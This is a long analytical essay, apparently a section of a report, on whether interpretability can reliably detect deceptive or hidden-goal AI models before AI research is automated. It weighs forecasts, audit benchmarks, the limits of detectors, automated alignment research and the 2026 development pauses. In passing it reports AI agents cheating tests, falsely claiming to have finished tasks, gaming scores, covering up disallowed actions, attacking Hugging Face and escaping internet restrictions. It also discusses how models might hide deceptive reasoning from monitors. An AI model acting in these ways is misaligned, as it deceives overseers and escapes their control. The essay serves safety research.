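Forecasts by Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have erred in the other direction. He expected AI to write 90 per cent of code by some point between June and September 2025, and perhaps essentially all of it by March 2026. Greenblatt judged that the first forecast had failed, though he found the details complicated. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. Even at the company most likely to meet Amodei's first forecast, the reported figure was still below 90 per cent eight months after the forecast window closed.

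His larger forecast was that "powerful AI" would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. He meant systems that surpass Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work on their own for days or weeks, and run in millions of copies. Greenblatt put the probability at about 6 per cent and proposed counting the forecast as false if AI clearly could not automate AI research by July 2027.

He also worked out the interim milestones to expect if Anthropic was right. By September 2026, AI would usually complete engineering tasks that take a decent engineer many months, and engineers would work five times as fast. OpenAI's agents were far short of the first milestone in October, with a success rate of 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The Anthropic employees who reported a twelvefold gain were well past the second, if their reports are accurate. The forecast could still prove right, but AI would now have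 to improve very rapidly.

In October 2025, OpenAI set a target of having an AI "research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, it announced that it had met the target, based on its own definition and measurements.

Greenblatt thought in late 2025 that actual progress was somewhat behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, while Mowshowitz considers the acceleration that METR found to be several months ahead of it.

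These cases suggest that AI tends to pass tests sooner than people forecast, although Amodei's forecast of when it would take over a whole job was too early. Tiers that depend on a test, such as OpenAI's cyber levels, are therefore likely to arrive earlier than forecasters expect. The record is much less useful for predicting full automation of research, because no forecast of that kind has yet come true or failed.

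### The tiers still ahead

One of the two important tiers that remain is CB-2, where the risk is misuse. Anthropic's Roadmap listed it in February among advances that might come "in the next few months", and the company's June assessment of Mythos 5 suggests that the model came close to it. Interpretability is unlikely to determine whether a developer can handle this tier safely.

The other tier is full automation of AI research, where interpretability could matter a great deal. Todd extrapolates that Claude will lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027. The extrapolation relies on Anthropic's ratings of its own work, which were done by Claude models. In those ratings, the share of work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. A few months of steep growth are a poor guide to how soon AI could automate the last and hardest tenth of the work.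 Mathur also reports, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, that Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January, which may slightly delay automation.

A date between late 2027 and the early 2030s seems most likely on this evidence, with a real chance of a later one if generating good ideas turns out to be much harder than writing code. Amodei bet that researchers would have an "MRI for AI" between 2030 and 2035. OpenAI's target of March 2028 falls two years before that period, the Metaculus date for general AI, October 2032, falls in the middle of it, and 2050 falls fifteen years after it.

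## Arguments about whether reliable understanding is attainable

On AuditBench, the best white-box tools still miss more than half of the planted flaws. Their scores could reach 95 per cent in a few years or stall at 60, and extrapolation can't show which, because a rising curve looks much the same whether or not it will level off. Any argument for or against a limit therefore has to draw on how networks and the tools work. Some arguments for a limit apply only to a near-complete account of a model, but others, if they are right, also rule out reliable detection, which would matter far more for release decisions.

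### Nanda's case against high reliability

A common argument for interpretability is that a deceptive AI can say whatever its overseers want to hear, but faking its internal processes seems much harder, so the only way to be sure of its aims is to look inside. Amodei made a weaker claim in his 2025 essay, that people would have to see inside models much more clearly to deal with risks such as deception. Nanda used to believe the strong version, but in May 2025 he argued that white-box methods also fall short of the standard it sets for black-box methods.

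One of Nanda's reasons is that the tools lose information. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's activity with some error, and researchers can misread the features it finds. Nanda suspects that models combine a clean, readable structure with a long tail of odd heuristics, special cases and half-learned patterns. He guesses that an important ability such as deception is in the clean part, but he is not sure. Sharkey and colleagues, including Nanda, Lindsey and Casper, list similar obstacles. Current methods leave errors when they split a network into parts, need a lot of computing power for large models, and describe what a network represents better than what it computes.

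Progress is also hard to measure. Nobody knows what is really going on inside a large model, so researchers cannot check an explanation directly and instead use substitute measures of varying quality. They have not agreed on what they are looking for either. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

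Nanda is more hopeful about showing that a model is misaligned than about showing that it isn't, because an auditor who finds no circuit for deception may have missed one. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that interpretability tools can't read them.

Of these reasons, lost information and hidden reasoning count most against reliable detection, because both lower the share of problems that a test catches. The difficulty of proving absence is mainly an obstacle to a near-complete account. A negative result from a detector with a measured hit rate of 95 per cent doesn't prove that a hidden goal is absent, but in the earlier example it cut the estimated chance of one from 10 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

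Nanda also set a very high standard. By high reliability he meant roughly a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he was thinking of superintelligence, AI far smarter than any person. Testing could hardly establish that figure, because it would take nearly 3,000 successes in a row, compared with 59 for a success rate of 95 per cent. A developer could fall well short of Nanda's standard and still have a test worth basing a decision on.

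When a reader pointed to probes that had detected deception with 95 to 99 per cent accuracy, Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99 per cent confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models, though he thought they might on a well-studied model in a well-studied domain. His doubts are therefore about how well results generalize, which is also the main weakness of planted-flaw audits.

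Nanda wasn't very confident in any of this, because he was predicting future research. He made a large exception for automated researchers, which might do the equivalent of thousands of years of work before superintelligence arrives. They could, for example, inspect every feature in a model one by one, and he said he couldn't reason well about what they would find. His ceiling therefore applies to human researchers using roughly today's methods. Two months later he told Wiblin that he saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking, though he still wanted interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several.

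### Running only the part that people understand

Nanda asked whether an auditor would have to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model to rule out deception. One reader answered that at 99.9 per cent the auditor wouldn't need to rule it out, because the developer could build a new model from the explained part and run that instead. The new model would leave out the remaining 0.1 per cent and any deception in it. If it were good enough, it could do research or supervise the original.

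This is a clever answer because it replaces an unprovable negative with a performance test that anyone can run. One sceptic agreed in principle but said that explanations so far had captured only about 20 to 50 per cent of the tiny parts of models they described.

Such percentages usually come from a calculation of this kind. Researchers replace one part of a model with its average output and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Then they replace the part with whatever their explanation says it should output, and measure again:

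share explained = (*E*ₐ − *E*ₓ) / (*E*ₐ − *E*₀)

*E*₀ is the intact model's prediction error, *E*ₐ is the error with the average in place, and *E*ₓ is the error with the explanation in place. If these are 3.0, 4.0 and 3.2, the explanation recovers 0.8 of the 1.0 lost, or 80 per cent.

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an earlier debate between Nanda and sceptics of the field, gives figures for how much of the behaviour of parts of language models researchers have explained. Induction heads are parts that continue repeated sequences: after "A B" and a later "A", they predict "B". The participants estimated that this simple rule explains about 10 to 20 per cent of what the heads do. For a component of GPT-2 Small that stops the model from copying earlier words, researchers' account explained 77 per cent of its effect, but a more specific version explained only 30 to 40 per cent.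 Redwood Research explained 86 per cent in a two-layer model after refining its hypothesis about induction four times, and by then it did not expect to reach a hypothesis that people could fully understand.

High scores can be misleading too. Suppose that guessing from word frequencies alone gives an error of 7.0, a weaker model gives 2.1 and a stronger one 2.0. An explanation of the stronger model that covered only what the weaker one can do would score 98 per cent but leave out everything that made the stronger model more dangerous. One participant in the debate estimated, very roughly, that any score below 98 per cent would take GPT-4 back to the level of GPT-3.5.

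Nanda answered that the differences that matter for safety probably lie in a few crucial places where the stronger model gets something right, and that part of the missing percentage arises because replacing components is a clumsy method. Both points are plausible, but the score still isn't a reliable guide to safety, because it can't show whether an explanation covers those few places.

Whether deception would fall in the explained part or the remainder depends on how often the model uses it. If a model behaves well throughout training only because it is scheming, the scheming contributes to many answers, and an explanation that omits it shouldn't reach 99.9 per cent. A backdoor that activates on one input in a million adds almost nothing to the average error, so it could easily be in the remainder. Running only the explained part would help most in this case.

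But the developer would have to understand that part in a strict sense. An autoencoder's reconstruction can carry extra information in the exact strength of each feature, and the labels may not describe the features quite accurately. A model rebuilt that way might therefore reproduce the deception. To close this gap, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, proposes a test in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers would replace a model's real activity with the activity that someone would predict from the written explanations, then check that the model's performance does not drop. Gao reports that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest measures researchers can devise.

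A rebuilt model that passed would still contain a vast number of small heuristics, and nobody can be sure what they would do in combination. Even so, the reader's proposal is the most convincing description so far of how a near-complete account could be useful. Developers are still very far from being able to carry it out.

### Networks as complex systems

The gap might never close. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argue that the field rests on a mistaken assumption and that years of effort have failed to provide insight into how AI behaves. They see a network as a complex system, whose behaviour comes from so many interacting parts that no explanation short enough for a person to grasp would also be accurate.

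The number of pairs of neurons makes a network hard to describe in full. One 20-word sentence about each neuron in a network of a million would come to 20 million words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would finish in about 33 working weeks, which is tedious but possible. Reading a sentence of the same length about each of the 500 billion pairs would take more than 300,000 working years.

A critic of Gao's essay makes a related argument that full understanding is unattainable if it means that one person can answer any question about a model, because the world is very detailed, models absorb much of that detail, and no human mind can hold it all. Looking up only the details relevant to a question would not make the answer certain, since the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which again requires the whole model. The critic says that even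 a well-supported answer is difficult to get in practice, because when researchers switch off one component, others often compensate, so the experiment understates what the component was doing.

The explanation for some of a model's behaviour lies outside the model. If a model's rule is to look up a recipe and follow it, a perfect account of the network isn't enough to predict what the model will cook. Agents that browse the web and run code are often in this position, and the best way to predict what they will do may be to run them in the same environment.

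This is a strong case against a near-complete account, and Redwood's experience with induction heads fits it, since explanations became less simple as they became more accurate. The case against reliable detection is weaker. Meteorologists issue storm warnings with known error rates without being able to explain every gust of wind. Hendrycks and Hiscott also go too far in saying that the field has provided no insight, since interventions in the Dallas study changed the model's answer as the explanation predicted.

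### What a deception detector would have to detect

The most serious obstacle to reliably detecting deception in AI models is probably that researchers have no large record of confirmed cases against which to measure a detector's error rate. Meteorologists can measure their forecasts' error rates because storms are common and everyone can see whether one arrived.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a detector's reliability is hard to test without examples of strategic deception that researchers are reasonably confident in. Many experiments tell a model to play a deceptive character. The model may then intend to deceive, or it may only be following instructions in a story, so a probe that scores 99 per cent on such examples might be detecting role-play. AI agents have since tried to cover up disallowed actions in real incidents, so better examples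 may now exist. But someone still has to establish that the model meant to deceive, which is what the detector is supposed to reveal.

*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* argues that researchers probably couldn't build a reliable detector even with much better interpretability tools, because they don't know how what a circuit computes is connected to what a model intends. For example, a feature for guns may mean only that a model can recognise a gun. Whether the feature makes the model dangerous depends on how the rest of the network uses it.

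A deceptive model may also have no deceptive thoughts to detect during a test, as Hubinger has pointed out. It might behave well because that is generally a good way to gain influence while somebody else is in charge, and work out how to use an opportunity only when one appears. He compares it to a factory cleaning robot, which has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. An auditor who read all of the model's thoughts during an ordinary task would find no plan to deceive. The auditor would have to put the model in a situation where it appeared to have a real opportunity and then examine its internals, so reliable detection depends partly on good black-box tests.

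One reader of Nanda's argument thought the task could be easier, because a nearly aligned and very capable model will understand that its developers want it to be safe, and will either help them make its successor safer or pretend to. Interpretability would then need only to show whether deception is rising or falling from one generation to the next. Measuring a trend is easier than certifying a model, but the argument holds only if a dangerous model knows it is deceiving people. A model that sincerely believed people would be better off under its control might show no sign of deception.

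Deliberate hiding is harder to assess. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* concedes that weights can in theory hide arbitrary deception from any tool, in effect encrypting the model's thoughts, but training would still have to produce such weights. Developers train a model's answers to sound friendly and honest, which puts much more pressure on what it says than on how it computes. For now, its internals may therefore be more reliable evidence than its answers. That advantage would shrink if developers began training models against their own detectors, since a model can pass a detector either by losing the bad goal or by representing it in a way the detector misses.

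The sceptics have shown why a detector that works in tests might not work on a real deceiver, but not that reliable detection is impossible. A developer could make progress by collecting confirmed incidents of deception, keeping detectors out of training, and testing models in situations that look like real opportunities to deceive.

### Why optimists think networks can be understood

Chris Potts of Stanford was unimpressed by Cammarata's recent claims about single neurons but is optimistic about the field. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things, because people designed and built them and they are closed, deterministic systems, and that biologists haven't given up. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* makes the same comparison. Biologists work with imperfect measurements,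 whereas a researcher with the weights can record everything in a network and repeat an experiment as often as the computing budget allows.

This is a real advantage, and researchers could not have tested the Dallas circuit without it. It applies to detection as well as to complete accounts. But researchers can see every number in a model without knowing what the numbers do. AlgZoo, released in January 2026, is a collection of uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 weights each, few enough to print on a few sheets of paper. A neuroscientist who replied to Nanda said that easier experiments don't get past the fundamental problems the two fields share.

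Goodfire also argues that networks are more orderly than their size suggests. Its researchers recovered a species' place on the tree of life from the activity of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Others have found that language models represent numbers along helices and add them by a kind of rotation. These findings count against the idea that networks are too disordered to understand, though researchers may have found the orderly parts first.

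The field is also young. In 2025 Goodfire's best guess was that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time. Other areas of AI, such as computer vision, went from academic curiosities to major technologies within a few years once they grew. This is a good reason not to treat the limits of current results as permanent, but it gives little indication of how long success will take. Goodfire, which sells interpretability, accepts that success is "not guaranteed" and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people can ultimately explain.

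Potts conceded more in August 2025, when he wrote that he had no success story to offer in which interpretability had made AI safer. When an update made ChatGPT extremely flattering that spring, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it without finding a circuit. Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, soon after Potts wrote, probably qualifies as a modest success. Potts also said that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk, he would rely on massive adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term, and invest in interpretability for the day when those tests began to fail.

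Gao defends the full ambition that Google DeepMind's team has moved away from. He sees Anthropic's circuit tracing as another route to it that gives up some rigour so that it can work on frontier models. He compares shallow methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and deep understanding to using a proper debugger, which reveals wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know about. He adds that future AI will probably look very different from today's models, so someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

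Gao's best evidence is a comparison between two explanations. In 2022 researchers explained how GPT-2 Small picks the right name to complete sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to". Their circuit included more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500, and it left out the model's ordinary neurons. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the result in a day.

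They did this by training new models in which most of the weights are zero, so that each part connects to only a few others. Gao acknowledges that this makes the two circuits hard to compare, because a model trained this way doesn't need to be untangled. He thinks researchers could extend the technique to existing models. OpenAI's paper on the work, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, warns of "a long path" from these simple behaviours to the complex ones of the most powerful models.

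Gao expects understanding to compound along that path. Researchers who fully understood a small model might recognise recurring patterns, build faster tools around them and move on to a larger one. Cammarata expressed the same hope with his crossword, and if that hope is right, the small share explained today is a poor guide to the share in five years. But Gao's proposed next step is a fully interpretable GPT-1, a model from 2018, from which researchers would learn how to produce an interpretable GPT-2. He also admits that fully understanding neural networks "might not even be possible".

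One supporter of his programme suggested calling an approach promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Ten years from Gao's essay is late 2035, a few months after the period in which Amodei bet that an "MRI for AI" would arrive.

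## Whether automated research or slower development could change the order

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo on US federal policy, says AI companies project that it will take 5 to 10 years to understand models' internals reliably. It also says experts expect AI with general human-level abilities "by as early as 2027". Counting from 2025, when Amodei made the 5-to-10-year estimate, simple subtraction suggests that reliable interpretability would arrive three to eight years after that earliest date.

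The dates have a weaker basis than this wording suggests. The 5 to 10 years come from an essay by Amodei, who offered them as a personal bet, not as what AI companies expect. The 2027 date comes from a single scenario, *AI 2027*. The memo compares an early date for capabilities with a fairly cautious one for interpretability. The gap would have disappeared if the fellow had used Anthropic's own interpretability goal for 2027, which the memo leaves out. If the fellow had instead used the median AGI date from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, 2050, interpretability would have come first by at least fifteen years.

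Taking both dates from one person would be fairer. Amodei's own early date for very powerful AI was 2026 or 2027, so by his dates the gap is about as large as the memo claims. The memo is probably right that interpretability is behind. But subtracting one date from the other hides how uncertain both are, and doesn't show how much a delay or a faster research programme would help.

### From a gap to a probability

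Suppose reliable detection is equally likely to arrive at any time between the start of 2030 and the start of 2035, roughly the period of Amodei's bet. Suppose full automation of AI research is equally likely to arrive at any time between the start of 2027 and the start of 2037. Assume also that the two dates are independent. These illustrative numbers keep the arithmetic simple.

If detection arrives on date *R*, the chance that the tier comes later is (2037 − *R*)/10. *R* averages 2032.5, so the chance that detection comes first is 4.5/10, or 45 per cent. The table shows the results under other assumptions. Each year means the start of that year.

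| Change | Detection arrives | Tier arrives | Chance that detection comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2030–2035 | 2027–2037 | 45% |
| Tier delayed by two years | 2030–2035 | 2029–2039 | 65% |
| Detection two years sooner | 2028–2033 | 2027–2037 | 65% |
| Tier arrives during 2027 | 2030–2035 | 2027 | 0% |
| Tier limited to a narrower, earlier period | 2030–2035 | 2028–2033 | 18% |
| Both waits from 2027 halved | Mid-2028 to 2031 | 2027–2032 | 45% |

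The evidence on capabilities favours dates between late 2027 and the early 2030s, so 18 per cent may be more accurate than 45. A delay would also help more in that case, since two extra years would raise the chance from 18 to 50 per cent.

The two dates are probably not independent, because general progress in AI would bring both closer. But even if an early tier always came with early detection, the chance would only fall from 45 per cent to 40. The assumption that detection will arrive by 2035 matters more. If there is a 30 per cent chance that reliable detection isn't attainable at all, the 45 per cent falls to about 32.

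The last row of the table is the important one for automation. If AI speeds up all research equally, both dates move closer but their order is no more likely to change. What matters is the ratio between the two speed-ups. If automation makes capability research *c* times faster and interpretability *i* times faster from 2027 onwards, the chance that detection comes first is

1 − 0.55 × *c*/*i*

as long as *c*/*i* is no more than 1.25. If capability research becomes twice as fast and interpretability three times as fast, the chance rises to 63 per cent. If those speed-ups are swapped, the ratio is above the formula's limit, and a direct calculation gives about 20 per cent.

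### Why interpretability might be easier to automate

AI agents improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the result, and some interpretability research can be set up this way. One agent invents a method for analysing a model. A second agent uses the method to answer questions about the model's behaviour that are hard to answer but whose answers are easy to check. The method scores well only if it helps the second agent do better or use less computing power.

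For example, the question might be which of 1,000 candidate jailbreaks will work across 500 kinds of harmful request. Researchers could run all 500,000 combinations once, store the results, and score any number of new methods against them without anyone judging whether an explanation looks convincing. To stop the first agent from building a method that suits only one kind of question, they would also test its methods on questions it had never seen.

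This would be a big improvement on the substitute measures that Nanda's team found uninformative, because it rewards methods for being useful. It also has an advantage over more conceptual alignment research, where nobody can write down a score for, say, how well an agent has clarified what it means for an AI to accept correction.

Automated researchers have no stored answers to check their work against on the most important question, which is whether a model has a hidden goal. Running a model can show whether a jailbreak works, but it isn't enough to show whether the model has a hidden goal. Another AI could judge the results, but an agent that optimises hard against a judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Methods that automated researchers develop on checkable questions would therefore have to carry over to deception, just as methods tested on planted flaws have to carry over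 to natural ones.

AuditBench is an obvious target for automated research, since its 56 models come with known answers. An agent could try thousands of new tools on them, and the score would probably rise quickly, but the best-scoring tool might not work on other models.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The best evidence that AI can do useful safety research comes from an area related to interpretability. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) describes how AI agents looked for ways to train bad behaviour out of small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights.

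They chose ten kinds of failure that researchers can already measure: flattery, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, cheating on the stated goal, and hiding uncertainty. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude checked the code, and the agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the outcome, and all five agents could see the score.

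On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five tests, which rewards improvement on all of them. A method that achieves 64 per cent of the possible improvement on one test and 4 per cent on another has an ordinary average of 34 per cent but a geometric mean of 16 per cent. If a method brings no improvement on even one of the tests, its score is zero.

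The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the improvement was often partial. In comparison runs on flattery, for example, the full set-up achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for just one test, the result did not generalise, which is a bad sign for any attempt to automate interpretability with AuditBench alone.

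They also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers. The researchers had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and in all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

That comparison favors the agents because the people submitted an idea without ever seeing how it performed, whereas the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence that agents can produce promising methods for people to refine, in quantities that people can't match. They do not regard it as a direct comparison.

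The low cost is perhaps more important for comparing the timelines. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150. Goodfire estimated that the whole field of interpretability had at most 150 full-time researchers in 2025. At 2,000 hours each, they would work 300,000 hours a year, and the same number of agent hours would cost about $1.2 million, not counting the computing power for experiments. Cheap labour could plausibly make more difference to interpretability than to capability research, which already has thousands of people and very large budgets. This is the best reason to think that automation might favour interpretability.

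But the experiment did not involve interpretability. The agents changed how models behave and measured the change with black-box tests, so it is unknown whether a model that stopped deceiving people in the tests had lost the tendency or learned when to hide it. Better training may reduce the need for detection by producing fewer bad models, but it doesn't help assessors recognise the ones that remain.

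Chen and colleagues also expect the easy gains to run out. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because testing each one took only half an hour of training. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, so experiments on them would take far longer. The researchers worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, "where feedback is easier to obtain". If the same is true of interpretability, automation would make dangerous capabilities more likely to arrive before interpretability is ready.

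### Help that arrives with the danger

Nanda made an exception for automated researchers in his doubts about interpretability, and an AI that can do most of an AI company's research could surely do a lot of interpretability work too. But such an AI would already have reached the capability level that interpretability was supposed to prepare for.

The order then depends on how long agents are good enough to transform interpretability but not yet good enough to automate AI research. Suppose the tier arrives at the start of 2029, and agents become very useful to interpretability a year earlier. In the illustrative calculation, detection takes between three and eight years of work at the normal pace, counted from the start of 2027. People would do one year's worth in 2027. For an even chance of detection by the start of 2029, the field would have to do another four and a half years' worth in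 2028. If it doubled its speed, which is about what METR found for Anthropic's overall research, the total would be three years' worth, barely enough for the most optimistic case.

The period could be longer than a year, because agents can already label neurons and run audits. But the argument for fully automating interpretability depends on agents matching professional researchers on projects of about a month. That ability is far beyond what OpenAI's agents managed in October and very close to the tier.

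Someone also has to check the agents' work. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to establish that the next one is safe to use. They argue that the plan could produce convincing safety assessments that are badly wrong, even if the agents aren't secretly working against people.

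Their argument rests on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much a clean probe result shows about a model's real aims. If people reward agents for work that looks right, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones reviewers can't see. Current models already give reason for concern. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and in 29 per cent of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished.

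Bowkis and colleagues also worry about correlated evidence. If ten independent auditors each miss 30 per cent of flaws, the chance that they all miss a particular flaw is about six in a million. Ten copies of one model may all have the same blind spot, in which case the chance is still 30 per cent. A report that cites ten clean audits looks equally reassuring in both cases. In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose the mistake, but here the developer might deploy a dangerous model first.

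The problem also builds up over generations. If each assessment has a 95 per cent chance of being right, and each depends on the one before it, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60 per cent.

These objections are strongest where people have to take the agents' conclusions on trust, and much weaker for an interpretability tool that people can test themselves. If an agent invents a detector, an independent team can run it on a hidden set of flawed and sound models and count its mistakes, even if the agent is untrustworthy. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly, agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance, which a fresh set of test models would defeat.

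Developers can also use a weaker model to work on a stronger one. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The improved model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures, against 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the failures Sonnet 5 was working on, but it's encouraging that the model doing the work did not have to be the most capable one available.

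Automation will probably make interpretability research much faster, but there is no good evidence yet that it will help interpretability more than capabilities. Developers could influence which benefits more by deciding how much of their agents' time and computing power goes to each.

### Buying a year or two

Slower development could also change the order by delaying dangerous capabilities. In 2025, Amodei hoped that controls on chip exports to China would give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability before building truly powerful AI. He thought that without a lead, competition with China would make any slowdown essentially impossible.

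By September 2026, Amodei wanted companies to slow down deliberately because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He saw little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers, but he considered today's models a "gold mine" of evidence.

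In the illustrative calculation, a one-year delay raises the chance that detection comes first from 45 to 55 per cent, and a two-year delay raises it to 65 per cent. If the tier would otherwise arrive at the end of 2027, however, two years would be too short, because the earliest date for detection is 2030. It would then take a delay of four and a half years to give detection an even chance of coming first.

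The idea has wide support inside the industry. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter about it, which OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed. The specific delays proposed are much shorter than a year or two. Amodei (November 2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI improving itself. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait as an experiment.

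Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much these measures would delay full automation of AI research. His figures are medians from the AI Futures Project's model, with a lot of uncertainty around them:

| Measure | Delay to full automation | Added chance that detection comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months | Under 2 points |
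| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 0.4 points |
| Six-week delay to one large training run | 2–3 days | Under 0.1 points |

The last column applies Lifland's delays to the illustrative calculation. The first estimate generously assumes that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. Delaying a training run has little effect because the company's other research continues, although Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly understates the effect.

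He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate one. Amodei objects that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The measures Amodei proposes for now would not provide enough time to change the order by themselves.

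A waiting period would, however, give assessors the time they need with the model. At present they may get only a day before staff start using it. Sixty days would be just long enough for ten people to trace the 1,000 short prompts in the earlier example. Assessors could then get results from an existing method before a dangerous model starts working on its successor, although the method would be no more reliable.

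### What the 2026 pauses were for

Developers slowed down several times in 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks some of its latest models' reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards success at tasks. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

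OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, after an agent in training bypassed restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. By November, the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

The companies made these pauses mainly to contain agents and tighten controls, which was sensible after agents had escaped. None appears to have reserved any of the time for interpretability. Interpretability researchers may have benefited anyway, since the incidents gave them real misbehaviour to study. But the September pause also covered some uses of OpenAI's most capable models, and a pause that stops agents from doing safety research can delay interpretability as well as dangerous capabilities.

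Amodei wants to use part of any future delay for interpretability, along with better operations, alignment and more testing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In 2025, he hoped to use a lead entirely for interpretability, but it is now one of several purposes, with no stated share of the time or staff. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a deadline of 15 January 2027 for the company to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development or explain why it decided against one. That framework could specify what developers must achieve during a delay, including how reliably their tools must find flaws before the delay ends.
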